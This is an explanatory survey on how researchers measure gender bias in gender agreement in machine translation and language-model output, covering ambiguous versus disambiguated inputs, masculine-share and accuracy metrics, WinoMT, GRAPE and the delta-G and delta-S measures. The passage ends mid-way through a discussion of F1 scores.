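# Measuring gender bias in gender agreement when a person's gender is unknown and when it is known

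## Gender agreement, and when a text settles a person's gender

Gender agreement means that a word's form matches the gender of the person it describes. In French, Spanish, Czech and many other languages, adjectives, articles, many nouns and some verbs take one form for a man and another for a woman. English words mostly don't. A machine translation system working from English, or a language model writing in one of these languages, therefore constantly has to choose a gender for people, often without any evidence in the text. Researchers measure gender bias in these choices in two ways. If the text doesn't settle a person's gender, they count how many masculine and feminine forms the system produces. If it does, they check how often the form is right, and for whom it is wrong.

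### One sentence in four languages

*WMT24 Test Suite* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2024) introduces the problem with the sentence "I am happy". The English adjective "happy" has the same form whoever is speaking.

| Language | A man speaking | A woman speaking |
|---|---|---|
| English | I am happy | I am happy |
| French | Je suis heureux | Je suis heureuse |
| Spanish | Estoy contento | Estoy contenta |
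| Czech | Jsem šťastný | Jsem šťastná |

A French translator can't leave the ending off, because there is no bare stem to use instead. Sometimes another word avoids the problem. Spanish *feliz* also means "happy" and is the same for everybody, so "Estoy feliz" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender. An output that does not mark the person as masculine or feminine is a neutral form. Whether one is available depends on the word. The everyday Spanish adjective for "tired", for example, must be either *cansado* or *cansada*.

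Agreement can mark a person's gender on a different word from the one that names the person. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for labelling gender in English and Italian texts, gives the example of *insegnante*, Italian for "teacher". The noun has one form for both sexes, so the adjective shows the gender: *vecchio insegnante* is an old male teacher, and *vecchia insegnante* is an old female one. Italian nouns for objects such as tables and chairs have gender too, but grammar alone assigns it, so a study of bias can ignore them and look only at words whose referent is a person.

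Languages differ in where they mark gender. Rescigno and colleagues follow a common division into three groups. Finnish and Hungarian have no gender, even in pronouns; English, Swedish and Danish mark it mainly in pronouns; and the Romance and Slavic languages mark it across nouns, adjectives and other words. The difficulty arises whenever a translator works into a language that marks gender more than the source language does.

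### Ambiguous and disambiguated inputs

An ambiguous input is a source text that does not settle the referent's gender. A disambiguated input does settle it, usually through a pronoun. (The labels vary: Dawkins and colleagues call disambiguated inputs "gender-determined", and other papers prefer "gender-explicit" or "unambiguous".)

*Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) distinguishes two ways an English text can leave a person's gender ambiguous. One is omission. "I" and "you" carry no gender in English, so a speaker who says "I am happy" leaves out their gender without trying to. The other is deliberate neutrality, where a writer who could have used "he" or "she" chooses singular "they". A handful of the 21 translation systems in the study used more neutral wording in response to "they", but none reacted noticeably to omission.

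Changing one pronoun can turn an ambiguous input into a disambiguated one. Their smallest example is "I'm stubborn", followed by "I said to him". The stubborn person is the speaker, whose gender is unknown, so a Spanish translator could write *terco* or *terca*. If "I'm" becomes "you're", the stubborn person is "him", and only *terco* is correct. Two inputs that differ only in the gender cue form a minimal pair.

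A sentence that settles a person's gender can also be changed into one that leaves it open. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) replaced "he" or "she" with "they" and adjusted the verbs to get a matching set of sentences with no gender cue. *ACES* (2022), a collection of tests for programs that grade translations, instead cut the clause containing the pronoun. That leaves "The manager fired the baker", which doesn't indicate either person's gender. Adding "female" or "male" before one of the nouns settles that person's gender again.

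Strictly, the label applies to each person in a text rather than to the text as a whole. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a widely used set of test sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". The pronoun settles the doctor's gender but not the nurse's, and a Spanish translation has to pick a gendered form for both.

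### What counts as a right answer

When an input is ambiguous about a person's gender, neither the masculine nor the feminine form is more correct, but when the input is disambiguated, exactly one of them is correct. Both measures depend on this difference.

Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, illustrated the rule for the professional translators they hired. In one of their sentences, a farmer bought a book from a writer "and paid her", so in French *l'auteure* is correct and *l'auteur* is incorrect. If "her" was replaced with "them", the translators were to mark both as correct. Manna and colleagues say more bluntly that without a cue there is "no notion of correctness".

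A system can be biased even if none of its answers is wrong, but the bias is visible only across many answers. Rescigno and colleagues compared English sentences with Italian translations by TowerInstruct, a language model tuned for translation, and found 250 cases in which the model gave an explicit gender to a person whose gender the English did not specify. They count none of these cases as an error in itself, but 215 were masculine and 35 feminine.

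The same split appears in measuring the bias of software that scores translations without a human reference. *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses two formulas. For ambiguous inputs, the bias is the gap between the highest and lowest scores given to the masculine, feminine and neutral versions of a translation, so it is zero when all three score the same. For disambiguated inputs, where equal scores are not the goal, the bias is the amount by which a version with the wrong gender outscores the right one, and it is zero if the right version scores higher by any margin.

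Some researchers, including Dawkins and colleagues, would say that a neutral form is the best translation of an ambiguous input. They may well be right, but preferring the neutral form doesn't imply a ranking between the masculine and feminine forms.

### Hard cases

In ordinary German, "Taylor is an engineer" must use either *Ingenieur* or *Ingenieurin*, and a system might reasonably guess which from the first name. Saunders and Olsen (2023), in *Gender, names and other mysteries*, argue against treating that guess as knowledge. Andrea is typically a man's name in Italy and a woman's in English-speaking countries. The actor Taylor Lautner and his wife share both a first name and a surname. Some people choose a name because it signals no gender. Saunders and Olsen also cite an opposing view from Wang and colleagues (2022), who want systems to rely on the name when there is no other evidence.

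The dispute matters because names are common. In a large collection of English–French film and television subtitles, Saunders and Olsen's search found likely names in 42.8% of lines (about a fifth of the matches were false positives) and gendered pronouns in only 14.8%. Rescigno and colleagues label names as ambiguous unless the text gives the full name of a well-known public figure whose gender they can check. This seems right for measurement, because a first name is a stereotype cue, a word that, like "nurse", suggests a gender without settling it. If a test marked *Ingenieurin* wrong for Taylor, it would be scoring the translation against its designer's guess about Taylor's gender.

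Saunders and Olsen also trust pronouns less than most do. In "The nurse finished his work," "his" seems to refer to the nurse, but if the sentence before it is "The technician left early," it may refer to the technician. Whether a text settles the nurse's gender therefore depends on how much of it the system receives, and test designers can be certain only by assuming there was no earlier sentence. That assumption is safe for invented examples but much less so for lines taken from a film.

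**"They" for a non-binary person.** Singular "they" can mean that the writer doesn't know or won't specify someone's gender. It can also be the pronoun of a particular non-binary person, in which case the gender is settled and the masculine and feminine forms are both wrong. *FairTranslate* (2025), an English–French test set, covers this second use and takes the recent French pronoun *iel* as the correct translation. The two uses look identical in writing. Manna and colleagues read every "they" in their set as gender unknown, which is reasonable because the people in it are invented and there is nothing more to know about them. The same reading would be a mistake in a news story about a singer who has publicly asked for "they". "They" can also be read as plural. In Manna and colleagues' sample sentence, a developer visits a hairdresser "because they needed to cut their hair", which could,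 less naturally, refer to both people. *FairTranslate* therefore treats telling singular "they" from plural as a separate task.

*Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) uses the term "masculine generics" for masculine forms that writers intend to cover everyone, as in *Un athlète doit s'entrainer régulièrement*, "an athlete must train regularly". These forms cause problems in both the source text and the translation. In an English source, "any driver in violation will lose his license" doesn't indicate the driver's gender, so a program that searches for "his" would wrongly classify the gender as known.

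When a system outputs *heureux* for a speaker of unknown gender, it makes sense to count the form as masculine, as Rescigno and colleagues do with such forms, while remembering that grammar books accept it as the traditional default. Readers mostly don't take these forms as neutral. Doyen and Todirascu review a 2008 experiment by Gygax and colleagues, in which people read role nouns such as "social workers" and then judged continuations that mentioned, say, women. English speakers went by the stereotype of the job, but French and German speakers, who saw masculine plurals, leaned towards men even for jobs they associate with women.

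A text can settle a person's gender even when the noun doesn't show it. The Russian word for "doctor", *vrach*, is grammatically masculine. A feminine *vrachikha* exists but is rude, so speakers call a woman *vrach* too, as Staliūnaitė and colleagues explain. Sometimes a feminine verb reveals her gender (*vrach prishla*, "the doctor came"), and sometimes everything in the sentence stays masculine. A scorer that looks only at the noun would mark a correct translation wrong. Polish has a milder version of the problem. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky, 2020) lists 16 nouns, including "mechanic" and "surgeon", that have no feminine in a standard grammatical dictionary. Polish speakers can put *pani* ("Mrs") in front of the masculine noun, and Kocmi and colleagues accepted that as correct, but the systems they tested produced a feminine for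 such words in only 1.5% of translations. So even when there is exactly one right answer about a person's gender, some words may have no form that expresses it.

### Reading the gender off an output

Both measures need somebody, or some program, to decide which gender a translation expresses. Most studies automate this with the procedure that Stanovsky and colleagues set up for WinoMT:

1. The system under test translates the English sentence.
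2. An alignment program called fast_align matches each English word to its counterpart, for example "the doctor" to *la doctora*.
3. A morphological tagger, a program that labels words with their grammatical features, reports the gender of that counterpart.

The noun's article often helps. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) applies the same pipeline to German source sentences and passes the article to the tagger along with the noun.

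Stanovsky and colleagues checked the procedure against native speakers, who agreed with it on 87% of samples. This is close to the 90% on which the speakers agreed with each other, and they disagreed partly because some of the translations were incoherent. The program's mistakes have recognisable causes. French and Italian shorten the article to *l'* before a vowel, so the article no longer shows gender. Hebrew spells the male and female "baker" identically. Spanish *sastre*, "tailor", has no feminine inflection.

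The pipeline often returns no gender. Kocmi and colleagues found that this happened for 10–15% of Czech and Polish items. They reduced the failures to below 2% with handmade lists of the likely translations of each occupation in every grammatical case. In Russian, where they had no such lists, the pipeline still failed on about 13% of items. Even a good list can't determine the gender of Czech *vedoucí*, "supervisor", which is the same for a man and a woman, so the team counted those translations as correct.

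The scores depend partly on how a study chooses to handle unreadable items. In Manna and colleagues' study, between 9.4% and 12.8% of items were unreadable, depending on the model. They counted these items as errors when measuring accuracy, following WinoMT practice, but dropped them when measuring the masculine and feminine shares.

Dawkins and colleagues instead look each translated adjective up in a dictionary. Their 2024 test suite consists of short dialogues for which they chose the adjectives themselves. The dictionary prevents mistakes with words like Spanish *rosa* ("pink"), whose -a ending looks feminine although the word does not change with gender. It also helps them detect when a system has switched to a noun phrase or copied the English word. If no dictionary has the word, they classify it by its ending. This lets them handle invented words such as *víktur*, an Icelandic adjective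 that a system apparently made out of "victorious" and gave a masculine ending. A small number of words remain unclassified.

Lookup works better for a test built around 350 known adjectives than for free text, and it does not account for meaning. In their 2025 paper, Dawkins and colleagues report that "thick" could be translated as a word meaning "dumb" for a man and "fat" for a woman. If both translations are neutral forms, lookup labels both "neutral" and does not record the stereotype.

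Neither method works well when a system gives the same person two genders. Rescigno and colleagues, who labelled their Italian translations by hand, found one of "you're still dry, you're just being nice" that used the feminine *asciutta* and then the masculine *bravo* for the same "you".

### Two early habits

Early work on the subject took two approaches, the first of which was to have a system translate sentences from a genderless language and count the pronouns in the output. English marks gender more than the source language does in this setup, since it needs a "he" or a "she". In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) put 1,019 occupations from US labour statistics into simple sentences of the type "he/she is an engineer" in 12 languages, including Hungarian, Turkish and Malay, and ran them through Google Translate in April 2018. The English translations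 had a male pronoun 58.9% of the time, a female one 11.8% and a neutral one 15.9%. In the rest they could find no pronoun. The imbalance was greater for science and engineering jobs, at 71.6% male to 4.2% female. The share of male pronouns also varied widely by source language. It was 88.4% for Malay and 5.5% for Basque, where most translations had a neutral pronoun.

Prates and colleagues had no right answers to score translations against, so they compared them with the American workforce. They assumed that a translator may reflect the real share of men in a job but shouldn't exaggerate it. Google Translate failed this test by a wide margin. Women made up 41.3% of workers by their figures, but only about 17% of the gendered pronouns were female. US employment may not be the right comparison for a Hungarian sentence. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*,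 repeated the comparison for Hungarian with workforce data from the US and Hungary and a survey of which jobs Hungarians see as masculine or feminine. They found bias against both genders, though far more often against women.

The 2018 paper also mislabels an example. It presents the Hungarian sentence *ő egy ápolónő*, which Google translated as "she's a nurse", as genderless. The pronoun *ő* is genderless, but the suffix *-nő* in the noun means "woman", so the sentence does specify the person's gender and "she" was correct.

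The second habit was to score translations against a known gender, as Stanovsky and colleagues did with WinoMT a year later. The pronoun shows which gender is correct, so researchers can mark a translation wrong without first deciding what share of doctors should be women. This works only where there is a gendered pronoun. About one in seven of the English–French subtitle lines in which Saunders and Olsen found a likely name also had a gendered pronoun.

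## Which forms a system chooses when gender is unknown

### The masculine share

Where no pronoun or other cue settles a person's gender, researchers can use the proportion metric, which is the share of masculine, feminine or neutral forms among a system's outputs. If a system produces M masculine and F feminine forms, then

masculine share = M / (M + F)

A system that writes 80 masculine forms and 20 feminine ones has a masculine share of 80% if the denominator leaves out neutral forms. If the same system also wrote 100 neutral forms and the denominator included them, its masculine share would be 40%. Both figures are legitimate, but readers need to know which one is reported.

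In the English–Italian data of Rescigno and colleagues, TowerInstruct produced 215 masculine and 35 feminine forms, a masculine share of 86%. mBART, an older multilingual translation model, produced 221 masculine and 29 feminine forms, or 88%. Each percentage describes only 250 cases, although the team tagged 909 English words as ambiguous. Several tags can belong to one person, and Italian usually drops subject pronouns, so many of the tagged words have no Italian counterpart that could carry a gender. The 86% therefore covers only the people to whom the translation gave a gender and leaves out many others whose gender was unknown.

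Other studies find a similar imbalance. *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) reports a masculine default in translations into Greek, German and Spanish, but not into Dutch. *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 and ChatGPT 3.5 chose masculine forms about nine times as often as feminine ones in Spanish, French and Italian.

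Lee and colleagues present this result as accuracy, which is confusing at first. Their test set includes both a masculine and a feminine translation for every person whose gender is ambiguous. In Spanish, ChatGPT scored 88.9% against the masculine translations, 11.1% against the feminine ones and exactly 50% overall. The 88.9% is therefore the share of masculine forms in its output. Any system would score 50% overall, because each form it writes matches only one of the two translations.

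### Default and stereotype

A masculine share of 80% could come from a system that prefers the masculine for everybody, or from one that follows stereotypes on a test full of mechanics and plumbers. To tell these apart, researchers can compute the share separately for inputs with different stereotype cues and subtract:

stereotype difference = masculine share with a masculine cue − masculine share with a feminine cue

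The overall share measures a system's default, the gender it tends to choose when nothing in the text suggests one. The difference measures how far a stereotype cue moves that choice. The cue is often an occupation, but it can also be an adverb or a description of the speaker's character.

A system can have either problem without the other. Suppose three imaginary systems each translate 100 sentences about a mechanic and 100 about a nurse, all of unknown gender:

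| System | Masculine forms for "mechanic" | Masculine forms for "nurse" | Overall masculine share | Stereotype difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90% | 0 points |
| B | 90 | 10 | 50% | 80 points |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 points |

System A strongly favours one gender regardless of the job's stereotype. System B has no overall preference but chooses forms according to the job's stereotype. B and C would look equally fair if only the overall share were reported, as would A and C if only the difference were reported.

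The overall masculine share also depends on the mix of sentences in the test. If B translated 180 sentences about mechanics and 20 about nurses, its masculine share would rise from 50% to 82%, although the system would be the same. A test of the default therefore needs either sentences with no stereotype cue or equal numbers of sentences with masculine and feminine cues.

A strong default also limits how large the stereotype difference can be. When both cues are equally common and the default form has an overall share p above one half, the difference can't exceed 2 × (1 − p). If 95% of the forms are masculine, for example, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. A system with a small difference may therefore still have learned stereotypes that its default hides.

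### Opposite biases that cancel out

Products can also be stereotype cues. *GENDER1PERSON* (2025) is a test suite of 1,000 English product reviews in 10 categories, for translation into Russian and Serbian. The reviewers write as "I", so the English doesn't indicate their gender, but past-tense verbs in both target languages do. In Russian, "I bought" is *ya kupil* for a man and *ya kupila* for a woman. Each system gets a score from −100, if it translates every reviewer as a woman, to 100, if it translates every reviewer as a man. If every translated review indicates a gender, the score is 100 × (2p − 1), where p is the masculine share, so a share of 60% gives a score of 20.

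For each language, seven systems were balanced overall because opposite biases cancelled out. They leaned towards men for some product categories and towards women for others.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Two systems translate 100 reviews of power tools and 100 reviews of make-up.

| System | Power tools: masculine | Make-up: masculine | Category scores | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
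| Sorts by product | 90 | 10 | 80 and −80 | 0 |
| Ignores the product | 50 | 50 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The two systems have identical totals. One way to tell them apart is to average the absolute values of the category scores, which gives 80 for the first system and 0 for the second. On real data, though, even a perfectly fair system would score above 0 by chance. If it chose genders by tossing a coin, its score in a category of 100 reviews would typically be within about 10 points of zero, and the average absolute value would be about 8. Only category scores well outside that range are evidence of stereotyping.

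### Unknown gender in 436 occupations

Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, looked for both problems across the whole labour market. They built GAMBIT, a set of 9,805 short English texts that mention an occupation without indicating the person's gender. It covers all 436 groups at the most detailed level of ISCO-08, the international classification of jobs, with about 22 texts per group. The texts are stories, news reports, statements, conversations and presentations. The team first searched more than 250,000 random real texts, but these covered only 43 groups, so they generated the texts with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts in gender studies, social policy and sociology then discarded any that weren't fluent or gave the gender away.

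Six systems, including Claude, translated the texts into French and Greek. Claude then identified the gender of each occupation in the translations. It did this correctly for 98.3% of French test texts and 99.5% of Greek ones, but Claude had also written those test texts, so its accuracy on other systems' translations may be somewhat lower.

The next table shows the team's scores for French, converted to masculine shares. The team based the groups of stereotypical jobs on Shinar's 1975 ratings, which it could match to only 97 of the 436 groups.

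| System | All texts | Stereotypically masculine jobs | Stereotypically feminine jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 | 97% | 97.5% | 71% | 26.5 points |
| Google Translate | 96% | 98% | 54.5% | 43.5 points |
| NLLB-600M | 96% | 98% | 53.5% | 44.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.5% | 97.5% | 38.5% | 59 points |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 93% | 97.5% | 45.5% | 52 points |
| NLLB-1.3B | 83% | 89.5% | 40.5% | 49 points |

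M2M100 has the strongest masculine default and the smallest stereotype difference. Claude's masculine default is a little weaker, but its stereotype difference is more than twice as large. A developer could lower a system's overall masculine share by making it use feminine forms for more nurses and cleaners, but this would increase the stereotype difference.

The systems use masculine forms almost as often for jobs in the middle of the 1975 ratings as for stereotypically masculine jobs, with masculine shares between 83.5% and 98.5% in French. They use the masculine unless the job is stereotypically a woman's. Midwives, nurses and cleaning supervisors are usually feminine in both languages. Visual artists and secondary school teachers are masculine, as are miners and judges.

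Systems also tended to choose the same gender for a group across texts. On average, a system used one gender in more than 80% of the texts for 374 of the 436 groups, and in every text for 293 of them. Only about 30 groups had a mixture between 30% and 70%. The choice rarely depended on whether the text was a news report or a conversation.

### What to compare the share with

To call a masculine share of 96% biased, a researcher needs some idea of what it should have been. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues build this choice into their score, GRAPE:

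GRAPE = (observed share − reference share) / reference share

A score of 1 means the system uses a gender twice as often as the reference, and 0 means the two agree. The team calculated the score against two references, an even split and the real share of men and women in French and Greek jobs. Google Translate's masculine score in Greek was 0.97 against the even split and 0.72 against the workforce, because men make up about 57% of the Greek workforce reference. In French, where the workforce reference is close to even, the two scores were close, at 0.92 and 0.89.

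Dividing by the reference magnifies errors in favour of whichever gender is rare in a job. Most of the systems used masculine forms for French administrative secretaries in over 80% of texts, although more than 90% of these secretaries are women. This gives a masculine score of at least 7. A system that used masculine forms for everyone in a job with 90% men would score only 0.11.

**An even split** is the simplest reference. It needs no data and reflects the idea that a translator with no information should favour neither gender. Farkas and Németh reject it because most occupations don't have equal numbers of men and women, so a departure from 50:50 may only reflect society. Like Prates and colleagues, they count only an exaggeration of the real imbalance as bias.

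**Labour statistics** fit that definition better, but researchers have to choose which country's figures to use. The GRAPE team used figures from France for French, though French speakers live in many other places. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), which applies GRAPE to translations from Basque into Spanish and French, uses figures for the Basque Country, where the source language comes from. Farkas and Németh used both Hungarian and US figures because a system may have learned its stereotypes from texts in either language.

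They also noticed that a raw comparison with labour statistics is unfair to a system that gives one answer. Suppose 60% of the people in a job are women. A translator could match this exactly by choosing "she" at random 60% of the time, which Farkas and Németh call an optimal probabilistic translator. Google Translate was deterministic, so it couldn't do this. The best it could do was to write "she" every time. That fails to represent the 40% of workers who are men, so it earns 40 error points. Writing "he" every time earns 60. Their bias score is the excess over the smallest possible error, relative to that error:

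B = (actual error − optimal error) / optimal error

Here "he" scores (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5, and "she" scores 0. In general, if a share q of the workers belongs to the majority gender, the pronoun for the minority gender scores (2q − 1) / (1 − q). For Hungarian statisticians, 73% of whom are women, Google's "he" scored 1.7. For a job with 99% women, it would have scored 98. The score has no upper limit, and the highest in the study was 173, so a few very segregated jobs can dominate an average. The median score among the biased translations was about 1, as for a job where two-thirds of the workers are of one gender.

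In April 2020, Google Translate chose the pronoun of the gender in the minority for 35% of the occupations, judged by Hungarian census data. It wrote "he" for 67% of the occupations in which most workers are women, but "she" for only 14% of those in which most are men. Judged by US statistics, these last two figures were 73% and 22%.

Under Farkas and Németh's proposal, a deterministic translator gets a perfect score if it writes "she" for every job with 51% women and "he" for every job with 51% men. Its translations then show no job as held by both women and men. Farkas and Németh define bias as the amplification of segregation, yet this translator amplifies segregation as much as possible.

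**Public perception** is their third reference. In a survey, 1,000 Hungarians each rated 20 of 100 occupations on a scale from very masculine to very feminine. Google's pronoun didn't match the public's view for 20% of these jobs, compared with 30% for the census. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues likewise found that their systems' choices correlated more closely with the 1975 stereotype ratings than with current employment in 11 of 12 comparisons, and equally in the last, though the gaps were mostly small. Comparing choices with perception helps show what the systems have learned, but perception seems a poor target because a system that reproduced every popular stereotype would score zero bias.

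Human translators face the same grammar as a system, but they also tend to use masculine forms when they don't know someone's gender. Matching them would therefore show only that a system adds no bias of its own. For a fair comparison, the translators would also have to work from the same text and nothing else. Lee and colleagues, for example, use TED talks in which the correct translation depends on the speaker's gender, which a translator who has seen the talk would know.

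The stereotype difference compares a system with itself, but interpreting it still requires choosing an ideal value. If 95% of mechanics and 10% of nurses are men, a system that matched the workforce would have a difference of 85 percentage points. Treating zero as the ideal means deciding that a job title shouldn't affect the gender a system chooses for a person about whom nothing else is known. That is a reasonable position, and the even split is based on it too.

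### One output or the model's probabilities

A translation model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it gives 60% to the masculine form and 40% to the feminine, and the system always outputs the more likely one, users see the masculine 100% of the time. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that traditional translation systems reinforce or worsen stereotypes because they choose by statistical likelihood and offer few alternatives.

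A count of outputs can't distinguish a preference of 51% from one of 99%. The 293 occupations with a single gender in the GAMBIT data may include some where the models only slightly favored that gender each time. Farkas and Németh found that capitalizing the first letter of the Hungarian sentence or omitting the optional article *egy* could change Google's pronoun, as one would expect if some preferences were close to even.

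Some systems choose forms at random, but favor the more probable ones. In language models, lowering a setting called temperature makes likely words even likelier. At temperature T, the ratio between two options' probabilities is raised to the power 1/T. Rescigno and colleagues ran TowerInstruct at 0.2 to get consistent translations, so the power was 5. A 60/40 preference is a ratio of 1.5, which becomes about 7.6 when raised to the fifth power, or a split of 88/12. By the same calculation, the 86% masculine share they observed could have come from an underlying preference of only 59%, if that preference had been the same for every person in the data. The 59% only illustrates how much the setting can matter, because the preference surely varied. Rescigno and colleagues leave higher temperatures to future research.

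A study of what readers will encounter should count outputs, since readers see only those. To find out what a model has learned, researchers should look at its probabilities or sample many translations of each sentence at normal temperature. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos take the second approach in their later *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* and argue that a model should remain uncertain when its input is ambiguous.

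### Is the masculine just the grammatical default?

The masculine is the traditional default in French and Spanish, so a grammarian of either language could object to treating most of these numbers as evidence of bias. On this view, a system that writes *un avocat* for a lawyer of unknown gender is following the rules, readers understand that the lawyer may be a woman, and a masculine share of 96% reflects correct grammar.

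The convention of using the masculine as a neutral form applies to people in general, such as "any student", and to mixed groups, but not to a particular speaker. A woman who writes "je suis heureux" has made a mistake, and no French reader would take it as neutral. So a masculine translation of "I am happy", or of a product review in GENDER1PERSON, is a guess about an individual's gender.

For general statements, the objection depends on whether readers take the masculine as neutral. The 2008 experiment by Gygax and colleagues suggested that they don't, and the best recent evidence, which comes from German, supports this. *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of a well-known 2001 experiment, with 2,697 participants across twelve laboratories, compared with 90 participants in the original. Participants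 named up to three celebrities in each of six categories, such as politicians or singers, and the researchers counted the women. Some participants saw the categories in the masculine, others saw a form that explicitly includes women, such as the German for "female and male politicians", and a control group saw neutral wording. Participants named more women after the inclusive forms than after the masculine, even after accounting for their own sex and how many women they thought there were in each category.

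The inclusive forms also led to less male bias than the neutral wording, so the masculine ending can't be the only reason people think of men. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, a research review, describes the same bias with neutral English words such as "the applicant", and even with the genderless pronouns of Finnish and Turkish. People seem to imagine a man unless something suggests otherwise.

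Studies of reading agree with the German experiment. According to *Resolving conflicts during sentence processing in L1 and L2*, readers of German, French, Spanish, Norwegian and English take longer over a continuation about women after a masculine generic, or judge it less plausible. *Can gender-fair language modify vocational representations* explains that readers expect a man because masculine forms usually do refer to men. However, *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men* cites two studies that found no effect. The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that readers treat the masculine as neutral, but much weaker on how much of the male bias comes from the grammar and how much from readers' assumptions about the world.

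Whichever side of this dispute is right, a system that followed grammar books in using the masculine for people of unknown gender would use it for nurses as well as miners. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it in 97.5% of French texts about stereotypically masculine jobs and 38.5% of those about stereotypically feminine ones, a difference that no rule of French grammar requires. A few nouns are exceptions. The usual French word for a midwife, *sage-femme*, is feminine even when the midwife is a man, so a careful test would leave it out.

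A grammatical default can still affect the difference, generally by making stereotyping look smaller. If a system follows the convention most of the time, nearly all of its forms are masculine under both cues, so the difference between the cues is small. This may partly explain why M2M100's difference of 26.5 points is the lowest of the six systems in French.

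## Whether a system uses the right form when gender is known

If a pronoun or another cue settles a person's gender, researchers can use the accuracy metric, which is the share of outputs whose form matches that gender:

accuracy = outputs with the right form / disambiguated inputs tested

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the errors are about men or women, so most studies also report accuracy for each separately. A system that always writes masculine forms scores 100% on men, 0% on women and 50% overall on a test with equal numbers of both.

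Many tests also divide their items by stereotype. A female nurse is a pro-stereotypical item because her stated gender matches the stereotype of the job, and a male nurse is an anti-stereotypical one. A system that chose gender only by job would score 100% on pro-stereotypical items and 0% on anti-stereotypical ones. It would still score 50% on men and 50% on women, so it would look fair in results split only by gender. The always-masculine system would score 50% on both pro- and anti-stereotypical items, so it would look fair in results split only by stereotype.

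### WinoMT

In 2018, two research teams published Winogender and WinoBias, English tests of coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. Each test uses short sentences with one pronoun and two people identified by their jobs. Human readers agreed about 95% of the time on whom the pronoun meant, but programs often linked "her" to a nurse regardless of what the sentence described.

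Stanovsky and colleagues realised that a system translating into Spanish or Hebrew has to work out whether "her" refers to the doctor, because the form of "doctor" depends on it. They combined two coreference tests, Winogender and WinoBias, to make WinoMT. It uses word alignment and gender tagging and needs no reference translations, so other researchers could add languages with little work, which probably helped it become the standard test.

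WinoMT has 3,888 sentences, which researchers divide in two ways:

| Division | Sentences |
|---|---|
| By gender of the referent | 1,826 masculine, 1,822 feminine, 240 neutral |
| By stereotype | 1,584 pro-stereotypical, 1,584 anti-stereotypical, 720 neither |

The second division comes from *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues, 2020). The 720 sentences make up all of Winogender, including the 240 neutral ones. The stereotype labels for the other 480 are based on US labour statistics.

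The 240 neutral sentences don't belong in an accuracy score because an ambiguous input has no single right form. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that accuracy on ambiguous items rose in Russian only because the tagger labelled some masculine forms "neutral".

Researchers often leave these sentences in anyway. Manna and colleagues' overall accuracies for Italian match their separate figures for men and women only if all 240 of these sentences count as errors. Scored that way, a translator who used the right gender for every man and woman would get 93.8%, and one who always used the masculine would get 47%.

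In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial and two academic systems on translation into eight languages, though not every system covered every language. The results were poor. Commercial scores ranged from 28.9% for SYSTRAN in Ukrainian to 74.1% for Microsoft Translator in German. Google Translate scored 63.6% in French but 39.6% in Italian. Of the 31 commercial results, 15 were below the 47% that a system could get by always using the masculine form. The scores were probably low partly because the pipeline couldn't identify the gender in some translations and counted those as errors.

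They also added a second gender cue by putting "handsome" before each man's job and "pretty" before each woman's. Google's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. In one sentence, a janitor dislikes the baker "because she always messes up the kitchen". Google translated "the baker" as the masculine *el panadero*, then used *ella* ("she") for the same person. When the sentence said "the pretty baker", Google used the feminine *la panadera bonita*. A competent translator wouldn't have needed the adjective, because the pronoun already showed the baker's gender.

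### ΔG and ΔS

Stanovsky and colleagues summarised unequal treatment with two differences, which most later studies also report:

ΔG = performance on masculine items − performance on feminine items

ΔS = performance on pro-stereotypical items − performance on anti-stereotypical items

A positive ΔG means the system does better on men, and a positive ΔS means it does better when a person's gender fits the stereotype. The ideal for both is zero. In the 2019 commercial results, ΔS was positive in every case, and ΔG was positive in every case except Microsoft's German, where it was 0.0.

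Unfortunately, researchers disagree about what "performance" means here. Stanovsky and colleagues used F1 scores, which combine two shares. For women, recall is the share of women who get a feminine form, which is the same as accuracy on women. Precision is the share of feminine forms that describe women. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The measured gap between men and women depends greatly on whether accuracy or F1 is used. Suppose a system translates sentences about 100 men and 100 women, and uses the right form for 90 of the men and 50 of the women. The accuracy gap is 40 points. But only 90 of the system's 140 masculine forms describe men, so masculine precision is 64% and masculine F1 is 75%. Of its 60 feminine forms, 50 describe women, so feminine precision is 83% and feminine F1 is 62.5%. The F1 gap is only 12.5 points because every woman who gets a masculine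 form also lowers the score for men.

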